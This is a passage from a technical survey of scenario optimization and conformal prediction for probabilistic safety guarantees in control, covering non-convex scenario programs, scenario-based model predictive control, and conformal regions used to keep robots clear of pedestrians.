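Wait-and-judge also holds without the non-degeneracy assumption. Berger describes a 2021 result by Garatti and Campi that changes the equation for ε(k) only slightly, putting β/N in front of the sum and ending the sum at m = N − 1. At N = 643, the values in the table stay the same to the precision shown. In this version, k becomes the size of the smallest group of scenarios that reproduces the decision, usually called the decision's complexity. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this theory to decisions that must meet several requirements, each with its own dataset.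 It bounds the risks collectively, which gives a tighter limit on the chance of breaking any requirement than certifying each one separately.

### Programs that are not convex

The program for the robot in the open square is not convex. A neural network model of the robot's own motion makes even the passage program non-convex, because the positions are no longer linear in the inputs. In either case, the number of variables no longer limits the number of support constraints. Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, cite an extreme example in which every scenario is a support constraint, however many there are. Even when a limit can be proved, it may be too loose to use. They report that loose limits would require a thousand to ten thousand times more scenarios than necessary for scheduling power stations.

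Counting support constraints after solving is not a safe substitute. Suppose two recorded pedestrians each block the short route in front of them, so the robot goes behind them. As with two identical walks, deleting either one alone leaves the plan unchanged, so neither is a support constraint, but deleting both would send the robot down the short route. The two walks may also be far from the final plan, so a search limited to the active constraints would miss them.

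The designer has to find a group of walks from which the solver returns the same plan. Geng and colleagues call any such group an invariant set and the smallest one an essential set. The only known general way to find an essential set is to try all 2ᴺ groups, and for 643 walks that number has 194 digits. A greedy search takes far less computation. It removes one walk at a time, solves again, and puts the walk back only if the plan changes. The final group may be larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds because ε(k) increases with k. The search still requires solving a non-convex program up to N more times. At 50 milliseconds each, 643 solutions take 32 seconds, which is far too long for a controller that plans ten times a second.

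The structure of some programs makes the search unnecessary. Gallo, Falsone and colleagues (2026) study non-convex constraints in which the uncertainty is an added term that does not depend on the decision. Suppose that at each of ten steps the robot must stay at least half a metre plus the size of the forecast error away from the forecast position. Only the largest recorded error at each step affects the plan, so at most ten walks determine it, however many variables it has and whichever side of the pedestrian the robot passes. The designer knows this limit before solving and can choose N in advance. The drawback is that the margin is equally wide in every direction, even if pedestrians stray mostly forwards and backwards.

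### What a local solver does to the guarantee

Solvers for non-convex programs usually return a local optimum, which depends on the starting point and may be much worse than the best plan. This does not by itself invalidate the guarantee, because the bounds concern the violation probability of the plan the robot will follow. The designer can therefore treat the solver as part of the decision procedure, as Geng and colleagues do. Every re-solve in the greedy search must then use the same solver, settings and starting point. The plan must also satisfy the constraints for every sampled walk, and a solver that stops early may return one that does not.

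Stability is harder to ensure. A walk that the current plan already avoids can still alter the solver's intermediate steps and lead it to a different local optimum. The wait-and-judge equation and Berger's bound both assume that this cannot happen. The older compression argument does not need the assumption, and Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) based their general theory for non-convex decisions on complexity assessed after solving. The formula that Geng and colleagues take from that work is

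ε(k) = 1 − ( β / (N·C(N, k)) )^(1/(N − k)).

It comes from the same union bound, with β shared equally among the N values of k from 0 to N − 1. For N = 643 and β = 10⁻⁶, it gives 5.7% at k = 3 and 10.4% at k = 10, compared with 3.8% and 5.9% for a stable procedure. For a controller that relies on a local solver, the higher figures are the ones to quote unless someone has proved the procedure stable.

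Geng and colleagues test whether a smaller group of scenarios reproduces the optimal cost. The test should compare the plans themselves, because a plan that passes in front of an obstacle may have the same cost as one that passes behind it but carry a different risk.

### Software and repeated designs

*Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that solves a scenario program, computes its complexity and reports the certified risk. The tool handles linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs through 27 solvers, all for convex problems, and its developers leave non-convex programs to future work. It can therefore be used for the passage robot but not for the robot in the square.

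The tool first selects candidate constraints using the solver's dual values, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the optimal value. It checks that these candidates alone reproduce the optimum, then prunes them greedily. Under non-degeneracy it also gives a lower limit on the risk. One of its twelve benchmarks is a robot navigation problem with 118 variables and 500 scenarios. The tool found a single support constraint in this problem and certified a risk of at most 4.0% at β = 10⁻⁶ in 1.6 seconds, compared with an a priori bound of about 33%. A power dispatch problem with 120 variables and only 150 scenarios had a complexity of 34 and a risk between 7.9% and 45.0%, which rules out a 5% target. The slowest benchmark, with 3,127 scenarios, took 21 minutes.

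As an alternative to removing samples, Scen-Opt also lets the program violate any scenario for a penalty that the user sets. Each violated scenario counts towards the complexity. If the passage robot's plan violated five of the original 643 walks and three others held it in place, k would be 8 and the certified risk 5.4%. Because users are likely to try several penalties and keep the result they like best, the tool multiplies β by the number tried so that all the certificates hold simultaneously.

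A controller that plans repeatedly could learn its typical complexity instead of computing it. The algorithm in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) records the violation probability of each solution and fits a Beta distribution with parameters θ and N − θ + 1. When θ = d, this is the exact distribution for fully supported programs. The fitted θ then determines the sample size N for the next design. If the complexity is the same every time, θ converges to it and N eventually stays within one of the optimal value.

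Berger and Jungers tested the method with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1 in the notation used here. One test involved planning a path around randomly placed obstacles, a non-convex program with 200 variables. Across 100 designs, the risk stayed below 10% about nine times in ten, as intended, even when the obstacles' distribution drifted. The method missed its target on a different problem, which had 400 variables and widely varying complexity, and it cannot yet detect such cases.

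It also requires the violation probability of every solution. Where no formula was available, Berger and Jungers estimated it to within 2.5 percentage points from 10,000 extra samples per design. With a simulator, this may take less computation than solving an oversized non-convex program. If the samples are recordings of pedestrians, 10,000 spare ones would be more than enough to certify the plan directly.

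## Scenario constraints inside model predictive control

So far, the passage robot has needed scenarios for a single plan of ten speeds. Under MPC, it makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds and applies only the first speed of each. If the designer accepts a limit on the average failure rate over time, only that first speed needs a guarantee, and far fewer scenarios are enough.

### The loop

Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, set out the loop for linear systems. At each step a random disturbance δₜ pushes the state and may also alter the system's coefficients. The controller then works as follows:

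1. Measure the current state xₜ.
2. Draw N sequences of H disturbances, independent of everything drawn before.
3. Solve one program for H inputs that keep the state within its limits in all N sequences.
4. Apply the first input, discard the other inputs and the samples, and start again at the next step.

Each sequence produces its own predicted path, and the program minimizes the average cost of the N paths. The inputs are the same on every path because the controller has no information about which path will occur. *Learning-enabled Acceleration of Scenario-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) also describes a looser version in which only the first input has to be the same. This version accounts for the new measurements the controller will have when it chooses later inputs, but it also lets those inputs on each path respond to disturbances that have not happened yet.

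Every scenario adds a predicted path to the program, so with 643 scenarios and ten time steps, the controller must handle 6,430 predicted positions several times a second. The 2026 paper calls this overhead significant and splits the program by scenario and by time step to solve the parts in parallel. Schildbach and colleagues reduce the number of scenarios instead.

### Why only the first step matters

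With ten speeds to choose, the passage robot needed 199 sampled walks to keep the average risk of a whole plan at 5%. It needs only 19 to keep the average risk of the first step at 5%, however many steps it plans ahead. The first step takes the robot to x₁ = 0.2v₁, and each sampled walk requires x₁ ≤ Y₁ − 0.5, so the walk with the lowest Y₁ sets the limit. As with the largest of 99 forecast errors, a new walk has a lower Y₁ than all N samples with probability at most 1/(N + 1), which is 5% for N = 19.

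For other systems, the support rank ρ of the first step's constraint replaces d. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2017) defines it as the number of decision variables minus the dimension of the largest linear subspace that the constraint leaves free for every sample. For example, the robot's position after three steps, x₃, depends on the speeds only through their sum, v₁ + v₂ + v₃. Changing the speeds while keeping this sum fixed does not change x₃, so a limit on x₃ has support rank 1 even though it involves three speeds.

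They prove that a constraint of support rank ρ can contribute at most ρ support constraints. The proof repeats the Radon argument for d variables, but only in the ρ directions that the constraint can restrict. The leave-one-out argument then gives an expected violation probability of at most ρ/(N + 1) for that constraint. With m inputs per step, the first predicted state depends on only m of the H·m decision variables, so ρ is at most m. The designer can therefore use any N that satisfies

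ρ/(N + 1) ≤ ε,

and a longer horizon needs no more scenarios.

This bound holds at every step, whatever state the system has reached, because the new samples and the next disturbance are independent of the past. The expected share of steps with a violation is therefore at most ε over any mission length T. Schildbach and colleagues also prove that, as T grows, the actual share of violations is at most ε in the limit with probability one. This is because the difference between the number of violations at a step (zero or one) and its expected value given the past has mean zero, and the average of these differences tends to zero over many steps.

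The proof requires disturbances to be independent across time steps. If cold days tend to follow cold days, a building's current temperature carries information about tomorrow's weather that the samples lack.

This result has no β because the controller draws a new sample at each step, so an unlucky sample affects only one step. Drawing new samples is easy with a random number generator, but doing it with real data takes many recordings. A 50-step mission with 19 fresh walks per step uses 950, more than the 643 that are enough to certify a whole plan of ten speeds at β = 10⁻⁶. If the robot reuses the same 19 walks throughout, an unlucky set affects every step. If it also always goes as far as the sampled forecast errors allow, the chance that its true risk per step exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. With a fixed set of recordings, the designer therefore needs the data-conditional bound, which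 requires 90 walks for one variable at β = 0.01.

### Nineteen scenarios instead of four hundred

Schildbach and colleagues tested the method on a system with two states and two inputs. A random coefficient links the states, and Gaussian noise disturbs both. The cost function penalises distance from zero, but the constraint requires both states to stay at or above 1, so the controller lowers the cost by keeping them as close to 1 as it can. The controller plans five steps ahead.

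With ε = 10% and ρ = 2, the condition gives N = 19 samples. The state violated the constraint in 9.87% of 10,000 simulated steps. According to the paper, earlier scenario-based methods would have used about 400 samples and produced violations in about 0.05% of steps. With a horizon of 20 steps, they would have needed about 900 samples and produced violations in about 0.2% of steps, while the new method would still need 19 samples.

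The comparison combines two changes. The plan has ten variables, so the older average bound, d/(N + 1), would already have required only 99 samples. The support rank accounts for the reduction from 99 to 19. The rest of the reduction comes from giving up the earlier methods' high confidence in each individual plan.

The designer can also set a separate violation limit for each state. With 19 scenarios for a 5% limit on one state and 9 for a 10% limit on the other, the violation rates were 5.14% and 9.94%. The first rate exceeds its limit by less than the standard error of a 10,000-step simulation, about 0.2 percentage points.

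With only 19 scenarios, one extreme sample can sharply change the controller's input. Drawing more scenarios and removing the most restrictive ones reduces this effect. When the controller drew 5,723 scenarios, about 300 times as many, and removed 500 at every step, the standard deviation of the cost per step fell from 0.54 to 0.37, while the average cost fell only from 3.78 to 3.68. The violation rate was 8.74%.

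### What the average does not cover

If the steps are independent and the violation rate is 10%, all 50 steps of the robot's mission are safe with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Schildbach and colleagues had in mind uses such as keeping rooms comfortable or limiting the stress on wind turbine blades, where an occasional violation does little harm and the total over time matters more.

The same formula can still give a mission-wide guarantee through the union bound, which limits the mission risk to at most Tρ/(N + 1). For the passage robot, with T = 50 and ρ = 1, guaranteeing a mission risk of at most 5% this way requires N = 999 scenarios at every step. A simulator can supply that many, but using fresh recordings at each step would require almost 50,000 recorded walks over the mission.

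Both versions also assume that the program has a solution at every step. Schildbach and colleagues do not prove recursive feasibility, the property that if the problem is solvable now, it will stay solvable at later steps. Such a proof is difficult because the controller draws new scenarios at each step. The rest of the previous plan was safe for the old scenarios, but the new ones may include a worse disturbance than any drawn before. Schildbach and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable in practice for buildings. They also suggest soft constraints, which let the program exceed a limit at a penalty. Soft constraints ensure that the controller always has an input to apply, but they do not guarantee that the robot stays half a metre from a pedestrian.

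### Recorded outcomes and generated ones

Schildbach and colleagues allow samples to come from measurements or a random number generator, provided they follow the distribution of the real disturbance. With a learned predictor, some scenarios may meet this condition and others may not, but the solver processes both in the same way.

The designer can record either complete walks or forecast errors (residuals) to add to new forecasts. The residuals must come from data not used for training, since a network's errors on its training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data. If the next error is independent of the recorded ones and has the same distribution, the certificate applies to the real pedestrian.

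Alternatively, the designer can draw scenarios from the learned model, for example by sampling a thousand pedestrian paths from a trajectory predictor. Sampling takes very little compute, so β can be as small as the designer likes, but the certificate then gives the probability that another path from the model would make the plan violate its constraints. Drawing more samples does not make the model a more accurate predictor of real pedestrians.

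De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* that when a prediction model estimates the distribution, their guarantees apply only to the estimate. Their controller, Safe Horizon MPC, samples joint paths for all the pedestrians near a robot and limits the collision risk of a whole four-second plan. With ε = 5%, β = 0.01 and at most nine support scenarios, one of them removed to make the plan steadier, it needs 1,237 samples. The group's previous planner sampled each of the 20 steps separately and needed 75,946 samples for the same total risk, divided among the steps.

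The planning problem is not convex, and the greedy search for support scenarios is too slow to run between control steps. Safe Horizon MPC uses a solver that approximates the problem with a series of convex programs. In each program, only an active constraint can be a support constraint, so the controller counts every scenario that is active in at least one program. In 250 test problems, this count was higher than the greedy count in eight and lower in one. With 1,000 samples, it took about 13% of the computation time. If the count exceeds the limit and no earlier iteration produced a certified plan, the robot slows down.

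In simulations with eight pedestrians, the highest collision probability of any plan was 1.3%, below the 5% limit. A Gaussian method with the same guarantee kept this maximum to 0.16% but produced significantly slower motion, because it divided the allowed risk among all steps and pedestrians. De Groot and colleagues drew the pedestrians' motion from the same distribution as the scenarios to test the planner without prediction errors, so the results do not show how safe it would be with a learned predictor.

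A designer can also sample from a learned model without assuming that reality follows the model's distribution. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) fit a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to data about a system's unknown dynamics. They draw enough functions from it that, with high probability, at least one lies within a chosen tolerance of the true dynamics everywhere. Planning for all the sampled functions, with a margin for the tolerance and the noise, then covers the real system too.

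This method replaces the assumption about the distribution with a known limit on how irregular the true function can be, expressed as a norm in the function space associated with the Gaussian process. The required number of functions is

N ≥ ln(α/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C+φ)),

where α is the allowed failure probability. C increases with the possible distance between the true function and the model's mean, and φ increases as the tolerance shrinks. The number grows exponentially with their sum. With α = 5%, a sum of 5 requires 546 functions, and a sum of 10 requires about 81,000. The method is also recursively feasible, because the controller removes functions that new measurements have ruled out.

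### Scenarios from the controller's own errors

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) builds scenarios from recorded forecast errors. Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) forecasts without fitting a separate model. It expresses the system's recent inputs and outputs as a weighted combination of earlier recordings, then applies the same weights to what followed in those recordings. For a linear system without noise, the forecast is exact if the recorded inputs were varied enough. Noise and nonlinear behavior cause errors.

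The new version, Scenario-DeePC, first runs the ordinary controller and stores the error between each one-step forecast and the measured output in a buffer. During operation, it draws errors at random from the buffer, one for each step of each scenario, and adds them to the forecast. The planned outputs must stay within their limits in every scenario.

Errors from consecutive steps may be correlated. Zieglmeier and colleagues assume that the distribution of the errors doesn't change over time and that errors more than M steps apart are independent, so the controller stores only every (M + 1)-th error. They choose M by checking how quickly the correlation between errors disappears. This gives M = 0 for a simulated Boeing 747 and M = 2 for a pair of connected water tanks.

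Although the stored errors are real, the theorem bounds only the probability that another draw from the buffer would push a planned output past its limit. A larger buffer represents the real process better, but the theorem does not bound the difference between the two. Each scenario also consists of unrelated one-step errors, because the controller replans before it can observe the error of a longer forecast. The scenarios therefore do not reproduce any buildup of errors along the horizon.

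Zieglmeier and colleagues used 50 scenarios for the aircraft and 20 for the tanks, far fewer than the theorem requires. For ε = 10% and β = 10⁻⁶, it requires 19,497 for the aircraft, whose plan has 961 free variables, and 3,797 for the tanks. The support rank ρ helps explain why so few were enough. The constraint at any one step restricts only the aircraft's two predicted outputs, so ρ is at most 2. Fifty scenarios therefore keep the average violation probability at that step below 2/51, or 3.9%, under the buffer's distribution. For the tanks, with one output and 20 scenarios, the bound is 1/21, or 4.8%. The larger sample would also have made the controller more cautious. With Gaussian errors, the largest of 50 is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 19,497 is about 4.0 above it.

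The table compares ordinary DeePC with the scenario version when the target lay at the edge of the permitted range.

| Simulation | Violations, DeePC | Violations, Scenario-DeePC |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747, fixed buffer | 82 | 0 |
| Boeing 747, changing noise and wind | 97 | 11 |
| Two water tanks | 397 | 40 |

In the first test, which lasted 200 steps, the safer controller followed the aircraft's targets less closely. The typical velocity error rose from 0.74 to 1.08 feet per second, and the climb rate error rose from 0.35 to 0.80. For the tanks, the tracking error fell from 2.71 to 0.66 because the safer controller used stored errors to correct a systematic forecasting error in ordinary DeePC.

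In the other two tests, the controller kept replacing old errors with new ones. When the noise increased, violations rose until the buffer reflected the new noise level. The theorem does not cover this adaptive version because the errors no longer have a fixed distribution. Zieglmeier and colleagues also let the controller widen the output limits, at a penalty, so that every program has a solution. When it does so, the certificate applies to the widened limits.

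### Scenarios that are whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses scenarios drawn from a model. The unknown is a function that maps a controller's parameters to its performance or safety margin. The designer represents this function as a sum of chosen basis functions with random coefficients. To produce a scenario, the method draws coefficients and measurement errors, corrects the measurements so far for those errors, and then changes the coefficients as little as possible to make the function fit the corrected measurements.

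The highest and lowest values of the sampled functions at each setting form an uncertainty tube. Computing the tube is a scenario program with two variables per setting, the upper and lower limits. For one function on a grid of 1,000 settings, the program has 2,000 variables, and the standard bound requires 21,338 scenarios for a 10% failure probability at β = 10⁻³. Only 41 of them touched the tube. With the wait-and-judge bound, the final tube needed 674 scenarios, and the whole search drew 1,877 scenarios.

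The method used these tubes to tune a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm has to keep a pendulum balanced upright. It adjusted two of the controller's four gains and tried only settings whose lower safety limits were acceptable. Among these, it considered the settings that might improve performance or extend the safe region and chose the one with the widest tube. After 20 iterations the pendulum swung much less, and neither the arm nor the pendulum had exceeded its permitted angle.

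The guarantee is much weaker than this result. With 99.9% confidence, it limits each trial's chance of failure to 10%, and 20 independent trials at that risk would all be safe only 12% of the time. The method is also not a form of MPC. Each iteration is a complete run of the pendulum under fixed gains, so the computation can take place between runs. The paper suggests using the tubes in MPC but does not test this.

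The certificate depends on the true function being another independent draw from the same distribution as the scenarios. There is only one pendulum, so the 10% refers to the functions that the designer's model could generate, and more sampling cannot test whether the true function is one of them. If the true safety margin drops more sharply between two tested settings than the sampled functions do, it could fall outside the tube. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work.

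## The conformal bound on a predictor's error

Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, uses only a predictor's errors in recorded cases to bound its next error. It needs no model like the one behind the pendulum's certificate.

### From recorded errors to a region

Suppose the robot in the square needs a region that will contain the pedestrian's position one second from now with probability at least 95%. The engineer proceeds as follows:

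1. Train the predictor on one set of walks, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take N other walks, make one forecast in each, and record its nonconformity score, here the distance Rᵢ = ‖Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ‖ between the true and forecast positions.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
4. Let C be the p-th smallest score, where p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Draw a disc of radius C around each new forecast.

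With 99 calibration walks and ε = 5%, p is 95, so the four largest errors exceed the radius. For other scores, the region consists of every position whose score would be at most C. A region for a whole trajectory needs a score that combines the errors at all its steps.

### The rank argument

Let R be the new walk's score, which the robot will learn only a second later. If no two scores are equal, R has a rank between 1 and N + 1 among the N recorded scores and itself. Exchangeability makes each of these ranks equally likely, and the proof uses exchangeability only in this step.

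The pedestrian ends up inside the disc if R is at most C. This happens exactly when R is among the p smallest of the N + 1 scores, because then at most p − 1 recorded scores lie below it. The probability of this is therefore p/(N + 1). Since p is at least (N + 1)(1 − ε), the disc contains the pedestrian with probability at least 1 − ε.

Using N + 1 instead of N matters most in small samples. The ordinary 95th percentile of 20 errors is the 19th smallest, and a new error stays below it with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. The conformal formula selects the 20th smallest, which raises the probability to 20/21, or 95.2%.

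Rounding up adds less than one to p, so the probability that the region contains the outcome (the coverage) exceeds the target by less than 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 walks, the excess is below 0.1 percentage points. Equal scores, which can occur if a tracker rounds positions to the nearest half metre, can only raise the coverage, but they can push the excess above this limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the excess is then at most 1/(N + 1) plus the probability that the new score equals a recorded one.

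The formula also sets a minimum sample size. If p is larger than N, there is no p-th smallest score, and the only valid region is the whole plane. A finite region requires

N ≥ (1 − ε)/ε,

which is 19 walks for ε = 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

### What the training data may and may not do

The calibration walks and the new walk must be exchangeable, but the training walks can come from somewhere else. An engineer can train the predictor in one city and calibrate it in another, provided the robot will operate in the second. This works because the trained predictor is a fixed rule for turning walks into scores, and applying the same rule to exchangeable walks gives exchangeable scores.

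Scoring the predictor on its own training walks breaks this symmetry and usually makes the radius too small. Scoring two networks on the calibration walks and keeping the one with the smaller errors is a less obvious version of the same mistake. The guarantee no longer holds, because the calibration data helped choose the predictor. The engineer should choose between the networks using other data.

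Full conformal prediction avoids setting walks aside. For every position the pedestrian might reach, it adds the new walk with that position to the data, retrains the predictor, and keeps the position if its score does not rank too high. On a 10-centimetre grid covering four metres by four, it would retrain the predictor 1,600 times per forecast. Lindemann and colleagues use only the split version in their survey of control applications because this retraining takes so much computation.

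### Why a poor predictor still gets a valid region

The rank argument doesn't require accurate forecasts. Suppose the predictor forecasts that everybody stands still. It would miss a typical walker by about 1.4 metres after one second, and by similar distances in the calibration walks. The disc would be wide enough to allow for these errors and would contain the new position as often as a good predictor's disc.

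A better predictor has smaller errors and therefore a smaller radius, which leaves the robot more space. With a poor predictor, the planner may find no path through the square.

The limit on excess coverage applies to probability, not area, so a disc with exactly 95% coverage may still be larger than an elongated region with the same coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, and Lindemann and colleagues say there is no general rule for making it.

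The score can also use the Gaussian forecasts described earlier, by measuring each prediction error in units of the predicted spread. An engineer could then use the conformal threshold to enlarge Social-LSTM's 99% regions, which are too small. Their average coverage would be at least 99% for walks exchangeable with the calibration walks. Any other coverage level would need its own threshold.

### How far one calibration set can fall short

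The 95% is a marginal guarantee, so the true coverage for one particular calibration set may be higher or lower.

Suppose the scores are independent and come from one continuous distribution, and let F(r) be the probability that a new score is at most r. The values F(R₁), …, F(R_N) are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This coverage is F(C), the p-th smallest of these values, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and N + 1 − p. The result does not depend on the predictor or the shape of the error distribution.

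For N = 1,000 and ε = 5%, p is 951 and the coverage follows Beta(951, 50), which has a mean of 95.0% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. About 48% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 95%, but only about 8% give less than 94%. With 99 walks, the mean is still 95%, but the standard deviation is 2.2 points. More calibration data therefore makes a single robot's coverage more dependable, even though the marginal guarantee is the same.

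Testing on a finite number of cases adds further noise to the measured coverage. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the distribution of the share of cases covered in a new batch. If the engineer calibrates with 1,000 walks and tests on 100 others, this share has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so a result of 93% would be no reason to suspect an error.

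### Correcting for an unlucky calibration set

To make the guarantee data-conditional, the engineer selects a larger score. Vovk showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that split conformal prediction already comes close to its target for most calibration sets, and a small change to the level then gives a guarantee with confidence 1 − β. The simplest change is to replace 1 − ε in the formula for p with

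1 − ε + √( ln(1/β) / (2N) ).

Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives a short proof of the underlying bound. Let q be the smallest radius with a true coverage of at least 1 − ε. If the calibrated radius is too small, it lies below q, and so does a share of at least 1 − ε + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) of the recorded scores. But each score lies below q with probability at most 1 − ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of N independent events that happen exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Setting this bound equal to β and solving for t gives the correction √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

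With N = 1,000 and β = 1%, the correction is 0.048, which raises the level from 95% to 99.8%, so the engineer has to use the 999th smallest of the 1,000 scores. This is far more cautious than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variability of an event with probability one half, and an event with probability 5% varies much less. Lindemann and colleagues also give a version for small ε, in which the correction is √(2ε ln(1/β)/N) + 2 ln(1/β)/N. The engineer can avoid both approximations by using the Beta distribution to find the smallest p for which the coverage falls below 95% with probability at most β.

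The table compares the thresholds for N = 1,000, ε = 5% and β = 1%. The radii are approximate and, for illustration, are based on normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in each direction.

| Guarantee | Score selected | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 951st | 0.49 m |
| Data-conditional, from the Beta distribution | 966th | 0.52 m |
| Data-conditional, correction for small ε | 982nd | 0.56 m |
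| Data-conditional, simplest correction | 999th | 0.71 m |

The exact calculation adds three centimetres to the radius, compared with 22 for the simplest correction. The gap is wider in small samples. At the same ε and β, the simplest correction needs at least 961 walks to give a finite radius, while the exact calculation, which uses the Beta distribution, needs 90, the same number as a scenario program with one variable.

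An engineer can also keep the uncorrected threshold and accept lower guaranteed coverage. With 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality limits the shortfall in coverage to 4.8 percentage points for 1,000 walks. Duchi's sharper bound, which depends on ε, limits it to 2.8 points. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(ε(1 − ε)/N), and he shows that no method can improve on this rate.

All these data-conditional results require independent scores, not just exchangeable ones. Suppose 1,000 people will cross the square in random order, 50 of them runners, and the predictor's error is larger for every runner than for any walker. The engineer calibrates on the first 999 people with ε = 5%, so p is 950. If the last person is a walker, the recordings contain 949 walkers and 50 runners. The 950th smallest score then belongs to a runner, so the region contains the last person. If the last person is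 a runner, the 950th smallest score belongs to a walker, so the region misses the last person. The marginal coverage is exactly 95%, but the coverage given the calibration data is either 100% or zero.

Full conformal prediction can fail in a similar way even with independent data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, in large samples, the probability of drawing a dataset whose regions miss every new case is almost ε.

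### Why no method can promise 95% in every state

The guarantee also averages over the situations the robot encounters. If 90% of pedestrians are adults and 10% are children, a region that always contains the adults but only half of the children has 95% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are correct for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

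A designer would prefer coverage of at least 95% in each state x, where x is all the information available to the robot when it makes a forecast, such as the pedestrian's recent path and the positions of others nearby. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions if x varies continuously.

Suppose a method provides the guarantee. Choose any state x and any position y, even one 100 metres away. Let P be the true distribution, and let P′ be the same distribution except that, with a tiny probability η, it produces the pair (x, y). Because the exact state x has probability zero under P, a pedestrian in state x under P′ is certain to end up at y. The method's region at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − ε under P′.

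The method uses N calibration cases, and with probability at least 1 − Nη none of them is the added pair. Its regions under P are therefore almost the same as under P′, and they contain y with probability at least 1 − ε − Nη. Since η can be arbitrarily small, this probability is at least 1 − ε. The same holds for every y, so the region at x has infinite area with probability at least 1 − ε.

This applies even if the true distribution is smooth and simple, because the method must also allow for distributions that are neither. The method could do equally well by ignoring the data and returning the whole plane 95% of the time and an empty region otherwise. Assuming that pedestrians in similar states behave similarly would rule out P′, but the guarantee would no longer be distribution-free.

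A weaker requirement is 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Running the ordinary method at 99.5% coverage achieves this, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it (0.5/10). Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better than widening the bound for all cases in this way if the guarantee must cover every possible group of that size.

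Coverage for a few groups chosen in advance is much easier to achieve. The engineer sorts the calibration walks into groups, for example by how crowded the square was, and computes a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so each group needs at least 19 walks for ε = 5%. The number of groups has to stay small because dividing four state variables into ten intervals each, for example, gives 10,000 groups, which would need at least 190,000 walks. Research continues on targets between these extremes, for example in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025).

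### Regions that adapt to the state

A fixed radius is too large for somebody walking straight ahead and may be too small for somebody about to turn. To vary it, the engineer can train a second model, σ̂(x), to estimate the typical size of the forecast error in state x, and then use the scaled score

R = ‖Y − Ŷ‖ / σ̂(x).

The region is a disc of radius C·σ̂(x). With C = 2.4, an estimated error of 0.1 metres gives a radius of 0.24 metres, and an estimate of 0.4 metres gives 0.96 metres. The engineer must fit σ̂ without the calibration walks, for the same reason the predictor must be fitted without them.

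Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, adapts each end of an interval separately. For the robot in the passage, a model estimates two positions, a lower one that the pedestrian falls short of 2.5% of the time and an upper one that the pedestrian passes 2.5% of the time. The score is

R = max( lower − Y, Y − upper ),

which is negative if the pedestrian ends up between the two. The conformal threshold C then moves both ends outwards by the same distance, or inwards if C is negative. An estimated interval from 3.0 to 4.0 metres becomes 2.9 to 4.1 metres if C = 0.1, and 3.05 to 3.95 metres if C = −0.05. The interval can extend further ahead of the pedestrian's most likely position than behind it.

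Both methods keep the marginal guarantee, because they only change the score. How well they adapt to a particular state depends on the second model, whose accuracy no theorem guarantees. Suppose one pedestrian in twenty is a child, the errors are normally distributed, and σ̂ is correct for adults but half the true value for children. Calibration at 95% then sets C to about 2.6. The regions contain 97% of the adults but only 58% of the children, and the overall coverage is still 95%. A separate threshold for children would raise their coverage to 95%, provided the robot can recognise a child and the engineer has recorded at least 19 of them.

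## Conformal prediction regions inside model predictive control

The disc from the previous section contains the pedestrian's position at one moment with probability at least 95%. To cross the square, the robot needs regions whose guarantee holds jointly over all 50 steps, and a planner that keeps it out of those regions.

### Regions for a whole mission

Each calibration walk now supplies many errors instead of one, because the engineer compares every forecast Ŷ(τ|t) with the recorded position at step τ. The whole walk remains the unit of calibration, so N still counts walks. The engineer computes every radius before the robot sets off.

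In 2023, Lindemann and colleagues calibrated a separate radius for each of a mission's T steps at the stricter level ε/T, then used the union bound to cover the whole mission. With ε = 0.05, T = 20 and N = 2,000, each radius must hold with probability 99.75%, so the quantile rule selects the 1,996th smallest error recorded at that step. Only four errors are larger, so a few unusual walks determine the radius.

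The alternative is a single score for the whole path, the largest scaled error along it:

R = max over τ = 1, …, T of α_τ ‖Y_τ − Ŷ(τ|0)‖,

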